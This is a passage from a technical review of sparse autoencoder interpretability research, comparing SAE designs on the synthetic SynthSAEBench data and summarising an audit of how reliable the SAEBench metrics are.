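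The trees probably help Matryoshka SAEs, because the first group of latents can reconstruct activations fairly well by learning common, general features such as "dog". If 3,200 unrelated features are all equally common, no small group of them stands out as the best to learn first, and latents that blend several features may reconstruct activations better.

Trees can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and TopK again ranked first and Matryoshka last. With the number of active latents set to 100, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so only the results for the other designs conflict with their findings.

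The size of the SAEs may explain much of this conflict. If the average covers all 16,384 features, SAEs with 4,096 latents could not have reached 0.83, because each latent would have to represent four nearly perpendicular features and its similarity to them could average only about 0.5. The rerun therefore probably used more latents than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend, which would remove much of the cause of hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the training of their Matryoshka SAEs so that fewer latents would stay inactive.

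Choi and colleagues got yet another ranking. Their data had 768 dimensions and about 60 active features. With equal rates, the average similarity to the true directions after one-to-one matching was:

| Number of features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

TopK, which clearly performed best in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, did worse here than an older design. Less training may have contributed to the failures at the larger sizes, since Choi and colleagues trained on one million samples five times over, compared with 200 million in SynthSAEBench. They note that nobody knows which synthetic setting best resembles real activations. A result in one setting is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another in general.

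### Whether failure here predicts failure on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, but failure on it suggests that a sparse autoencoder design will do badly on language models only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other respects. The data's linear features make the task easier, but the amount of overlap between them could make it harder. They calculate that even trillions of features would overlap less in a modern large model than the features in SynthSAEBench do, because such a model has many more dimensions. A design could therefore fail on the benchmark because of interference that it would not face in a large model.

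They acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the shape of the hierarchy. Apart from the trees, the correlations are weak, typically about 0.05 between the underlying draws for two features. Using 4,096 latents also makes some failure unavoidable, since even a perfect encoder has an MCC of 0.87. An SAE that scores 0.79 is not far below that.

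Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs behave on this benchmark much as they do on language models. Matryoshka SAEs find better latents despite worse reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct better but find worse latents, JumpReLU and BatchTopK are nearly equal, supervised probes beat SAE latents, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. The first two patterns also held under changes to the correlations, the activation rates and the depth of the trees. This is good evidence that the benchmark captures some of what makes SAEs fail. It is weaker evidence than five successful predictions would be, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already knew of these patterns and deliberately included structures that cause trouble for SAEs. The ranking did change when feature strengths varied much more widely, and L1 SAEs then had the best MCC.

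Attempts to carry results over to language models have had mixed success. TopK's advantage on synthetic data disappeared on Gemma-2-2B, where SAEs with frozen random parts came about as close to matching it as they did to matching other designs. Korznikov and colleagues, who ran the test, suspect that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simplified data. Chanin could not confirm that Claude's improvements help on language models. The correction step seemed to break language-model SAEs at the strength that had worked best on synthetic data, and at lower strengths any benefit was too small to distinguish from noise in SAEBench. Chanin suspects that Claude had partly fitted its changes to the one synthetic dataset. The method from Choi and colleagues did make training runs on real activations agree more. However, their average similarity was 0.84, compared with almost perfect agreement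 on synthetic data, so real activations evidently have some property that the synthetic ones lack.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe one such property. In some networks, a few entries of the activation are large and almost constant. If μ is the average activation and w is a latent's encoder direction, the encoder computes

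w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

at the start of training. If μ is much larger than the variation around it, the first term decides the result. About half of the latents then start out negative on every input, and a ReLU keeps them at zero. With identical settings, 72% of latents were inactive on the protein model AlphaFold3 and almost none on GPT-2. Subtracting the average first nearly solved the problem. The offset b in SynthSAEBench has a length of only 0.5, while the activations have an average length of 28, so the benchmark could not have revealed this failure. The language models that Simon and colleagues tested were little affected, but the example shows how a design could pass the synthetic test and fail on a real network.

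### Features on curves and in regions

The benchmark also can't test what happens when features are not single directions. If a model places the seven days of the week around a circle, one SAE could learn seven latents, one for each day, and activate one at a time. Another could learn three directions 120 degrees apart and describe each day with at most two of them. Both would reconstruct every day perfectly. If the model uses the angle around the circle, neither set of directions is the true one, so MCC has no correct answer to compare them with.

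Another hypothesis is that the softmax function in attention confines activations to polytopes, regions with flat sides. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want to add such regions by letting several siblings be partly active, instead of having them strictly exclude one another. They also hope to add curved features, but expect that evaluating SAEs on them will be hard.

SynthSAEBench presents the poor results on linear features as evidence that current SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, whether or not real features are linear. The results do show that SAEs can recover features imperfectly even when all the features are linear. But non-linear features could cause further errors in a real model, and an SAE design that fixes the errors in SynthSAEBench would not necessarily fix these further errors.

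## Testing the benchmarks themselves

A new SAE may score slightly higher than an older one on SAEBench by chance, or for some reason other than better features. In synthetic data the true features are known, so researchers can measure how well an SAE recovered them and check whether its benchmark scores agree. David Chanin did this in May 2026 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the metrics in SAEBench. Chanin also co-wrote *SAEBench*, which has 15 authors, and SynthSAEBench, the source of the synthetic data.

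### Five requirements

Chanin argues that a good measure of SAE quality should meet five requirements:

- The score rises with the SAE's true quality, wherever researchers can measure that quality.
- The score rises as the SAE trains.
- Evaluating the same SAE again with a different random seed gives nearly the same score.
- Differences between SAEs are much larger than the random variation in their scores.
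- The ranking of SAEs stays the same under settings that should be interchangeable, such as probing with one latent or with ten.

No single set of SAEs can test all five, so Chanin ran three experiments: repeated evaluations of a finished SAE, evaluations at many points during training, and evaluations of SAEs trained on synthetic data.

The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretation, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), RAVEL and sae-probes. Sae-probes is a newer version of sparse probing, added after SAEBench was published. It uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five, and tunes each probe by cross-validation. Chanin left out absorption, which diagnoses one fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

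### Repeating an evaluation

Chanin ran the same evaluation five times on a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Because the SAE stayed the same, any variation in the results came from the evaluation itself, such as the random choice of latents to describe.

This variation determines how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be before the difference means anything. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ known exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs. The t-distribution allows for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.78:

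minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For SCR with 500 latents set to zero, s was 0.022, so the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.022, or about 0.086. If two SAEs scored 0.35 and 0.42, the gap of 0.07 would be too small to show that either was better.

| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
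| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

TPP was the least reliable relative to the size of its scores. With ten latents, its scores averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the minimum reliable difference is about 0.04, more than the average score.

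RAVEL's Disentangle score varied much less than the Cause and Iso scores that it averages. Iso had a standard deviation of 0.018, almost the same as Cause. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the actual figure was 0.001. Cause must therefore have fallen by nearly the same amount whenever Iso rose. A likely reason is that the learned mask swapped more latents in some runs than in others, which trades one score against the other. (An appendix to the audit mixes up the definitions of Disentangle and Iso, but the numbers show that Disentangle is the average.)

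These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. Chanin repeated the experiment on three more and suggests that the standard deviations differ by up to a factor of about two. But for SCR with 500 latents, they ranged from 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.060 on one for GPT-2 Small. Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. With three evaluations, Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s, although the paper states 1.6s.

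The threshold also applies to the two SAEs being compared, not to their designs. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same BatchTopK design three times, its Disentangle scores had a standard deviation of 0.049. A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs would be five times the minimum reliable difference, but retraining both SAEs could easily eliminate or reverse it.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with 50 or 100 active latents, on 1.5 billion tokens each and saved 28 snapshots of each SAE. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretation and Disentangle all rose during training.

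TPP rose for all four SAEs when the tests zeroed ten latents or fewer, but both TPP and SCR fell for all four when they zeroed 50 or more. At ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The steeper decline amounts to about 0.09 over the run, which is large compared with the Gemma Scope SAE's SCR score of 0.174.

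Chanin says the declines imply the "clearly incorrect conclusion" that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That is a little too strong, because the trend lines leave out the untrained SAE and the first 100 million tokens. An SAE could also get worse in one respect while improving in others. For example, a sparsity penalty rewards absorption, so longer training might produce more of it and make concepts harder to remove. The declines are a good reason to suspect a score, but showing that it is wrong requires SAEs of known quality.

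### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers developing SAEs usually compare small changes to one design. Chanin imitated this by training four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used. Each version had three training runs with different random seeds, and each run contributed nine snapshots, for a total of 108 scores per metric.

Chanin then divided the variance of each metric into three parts: differences between the four versions, between runs of the same version, and between snapshots of the same run. In simulations with pure noise, differences between versions accounted for more than 20% of the variance less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores passed this threshold. Four were basic measurements, such as explained variance and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three were sae-probes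 with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's Disentangle score.

The result for Disentangle is weaker than it looks because the simulation treated all 108 scores as independent, although scores from the same training run tend to resemble one another. Differences between versions made up 25% of the variance in Disentangle, and differences between runs of the same version made up 26%. An analysis of variance that counts each run once would give an F ratio between 2.5 and 3, below the threshold of about 4.1 for significance at the 5% level. The two sae-probes scores would still be significant. The Disentangle rankings of the four versions also agreed only slightly across seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

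On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR with ten latents and sparse probing with one, a different version came out best for each of the three seeds. Chanin notes that random rankings would produce three different best versions 38% of the time, so the count illustrates the problem but isn't further evidence of it.

Different metrics also disagreed about which version was best. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 among the four very different SAEs from the training experiment, but only 0.08 among the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. For the Matryoshka SAEs, the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4). These correlations are imprecise because each group had only four SAEs. Still, someone choosing between similar designs would learn very little from running one of these tests once.

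### Comparing scores with true features

A metric can be repeatable and separate SAEs well while measuring the wrong thing. The number of latents in a dictionary, for example, is the same at every evaluation and distinguishes small SAEs from large ones, but it doesn't show whether any latent is correct. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and compared each SAE's benchmark scores with its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its directions match the true ones.

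The comparison also included a perfect "oracle" and three deliberately damaged SAEs. The oracle's 4,096 latents have the directions of the first 4,096 true features and take exactly the right values, so its MCC is 1. Two of the damaged SAEs had random weights. The third had its decoder directions shuffled, so each latent was active at the usual times but wrote the wrong direction.

Synthetic vectors have no professions or languages to detect, so Chanin wrote equivalent tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are active together. The TPP task was to separate four mutually exclusive sibling features, and the SCR task was to remove one feature's influence from a classifier for another. Some tasks used rare features that an SAE with 4,096 latents would probably not have learned. An SAE should not score higher on a good metric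 for doing well on those tasks.

The table shows each metric's rank correlation with MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric ranked them in the right order.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
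| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the dictionary (10, 100, 500 latents) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but it could hardly distinguish a fairly good dictionary from a much better one. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

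TPP at its standard setting was unrelated to MCC. It tracked MCC better on features that the SAEs were not expected to represent, which suggests that a high TPP score reflects something other than a clean latent for each feature. But the result may depend partly on the dataset. Chanin also tried three altered versions of the synthetic data, in which features were active more often, less often or with more varied strength. With the oracle and the damaged SAEs included, TPP's correlation with MCC was between 0.65 and 0.77 on these versions and 0.18 on the standard data.

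With ten latents, SCR ranked the trained SAEs about as well as sparse probing did, but it placed the perfect oracle below 11 of them. More careful measurement would not correct this because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the disagreement comes from what the score rewards and not only from noise. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores.

Chanin does not explain this reversal, but one possible cause is that zeroing too many latents harms a good dictionary more than a worse one. Suppose a good dictionary has exactly one latent for the concept to remove and one for the concept to keep. Zeroing the first is enough, but if the test has to zero 499 more, they may well include the second, and the classifier can then no longer do its task. A worse dictionary that spreads the concept to keep over many latents would retain some of the information. If this is right, the reversal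 is mainly an argument against zeroing hundreds of latents. At the usual settings, the best evidence against SCR is its treatment of the oracle.

Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across the altered datasets. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items can change greatly when two or three of them swap ranks.

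### Shuffled directions

The damaged SAEs show which half of an SAE each metric depends on. Chanin repeated two kinds of damage on a real SAE, the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, using a reduced version of SAEBench:

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
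| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The shuffled SAE got full marks on both kinds of probing and on automated interpretation, because these metrics use only the encoder. Steering a model with this SAE would add the wrong direction every time. The most reliable metric in the audit, sae-probes, therefore can't show whether an SAE's directions are right.

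SCR and RAVEL clearly detected the damage. TPP also fell almost to zero, but its original score was so low and variable that the drop is weak evidence. SCR can therefore distinguish a working SAE from a broken one. Researchers mostly use it to decide which of two working SAEs is better, and it is less trustworthy for that.

### What remains uncertain about RAVEL

Chanin could not compare RAVEL or automated interpretation with true features. Automated interpretation needs text for a language model to describe, but the synthetic vectors don't come from text. RAVEL needs a model whose answers can change, but no model processes the vectors further.

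The audit nevertheless lists Disentangle among the metrics to report by default, because it is repeatable, rises with training and passed the test on similar SAEs. These reasons don't show that a higher score means more accurate features. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random ones scored as well on Disentangle as fully trained SAEs. Repeating the evaluation would make both scores more precise, but it wouldn't explain why they are so close.

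Disentangle does respond to serious faults. It was lower when Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions at random values, and it fell to 0.29 when Chanin shuffled them. That is well below the roughly 0.5 an SAE would get for changing nothing, presumably because the wrong directions ruined the model's answers. No one has tested whether the score keeps rising as roughly correct directions become more accurate. Such a test would require a model whose true features are known and whose output depends on them.

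Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the audit as a whole. The audit recommends some metrics that Chanin could not check against ground truth, including some on which partly random SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that a metric needs both repeated evaluations and controls suited to what it is supposed to measure.

### Using the benchmark after the audit

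Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. To improve the other metrics, Chanin suggests more datasets, more reliable probe training, and a fixed way of choosing latents instead of random sampling. Sae-probes already has the first two, which may be why it did best.

The recommendation weakens *SAEBench*'s case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had done best on TPP, SCR, RAVEL and absorption. Without TPP and SCR, that case rests mostly on RAVEL and on absorption, which Chanin didn't audit. Results on SynthSAEBench's synthetic data conflict. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but worst of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues compared.

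The audit also has limits. The experiments on training and on similar SAEs used only one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each of the four SAEs in the long training experiment was trained only once, and the Matryoshka SAEs were trained on only 300 million tokens, so they may still have been improving. The test against true features depends on whether SynthSAEBench resembles a real model. It also depends on tasks that Chanin designed to imitate SAEBench's, and different tasks could have produced different correlations. The repeated evaluations are better supported. They covered SAEs for three families of models, and Chanin's averages for the smaller Gemma Scope SAE were within 0.012 of SAEBench's published scores on every metric compared except SCR with 500 latents.

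Computing time is an obstacle to better practice. Evaluating the snapshots took roughly 500 to 650 hours on an H100 graphics processor, while training the SAEs took about 84. Repeating every evaluation several times, as the noisier metrics require, is therefore expensive for a small research group.

SCR and TPP remain in use. Ghosh and colleagues reported both in October 2026, with 20 latents zeroed, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) computed both in November, with 2 to 100 latents zeroed. Both scores fell during training for every SAE in Chanin's long experiment when 50 or 100 latents were zeroed.
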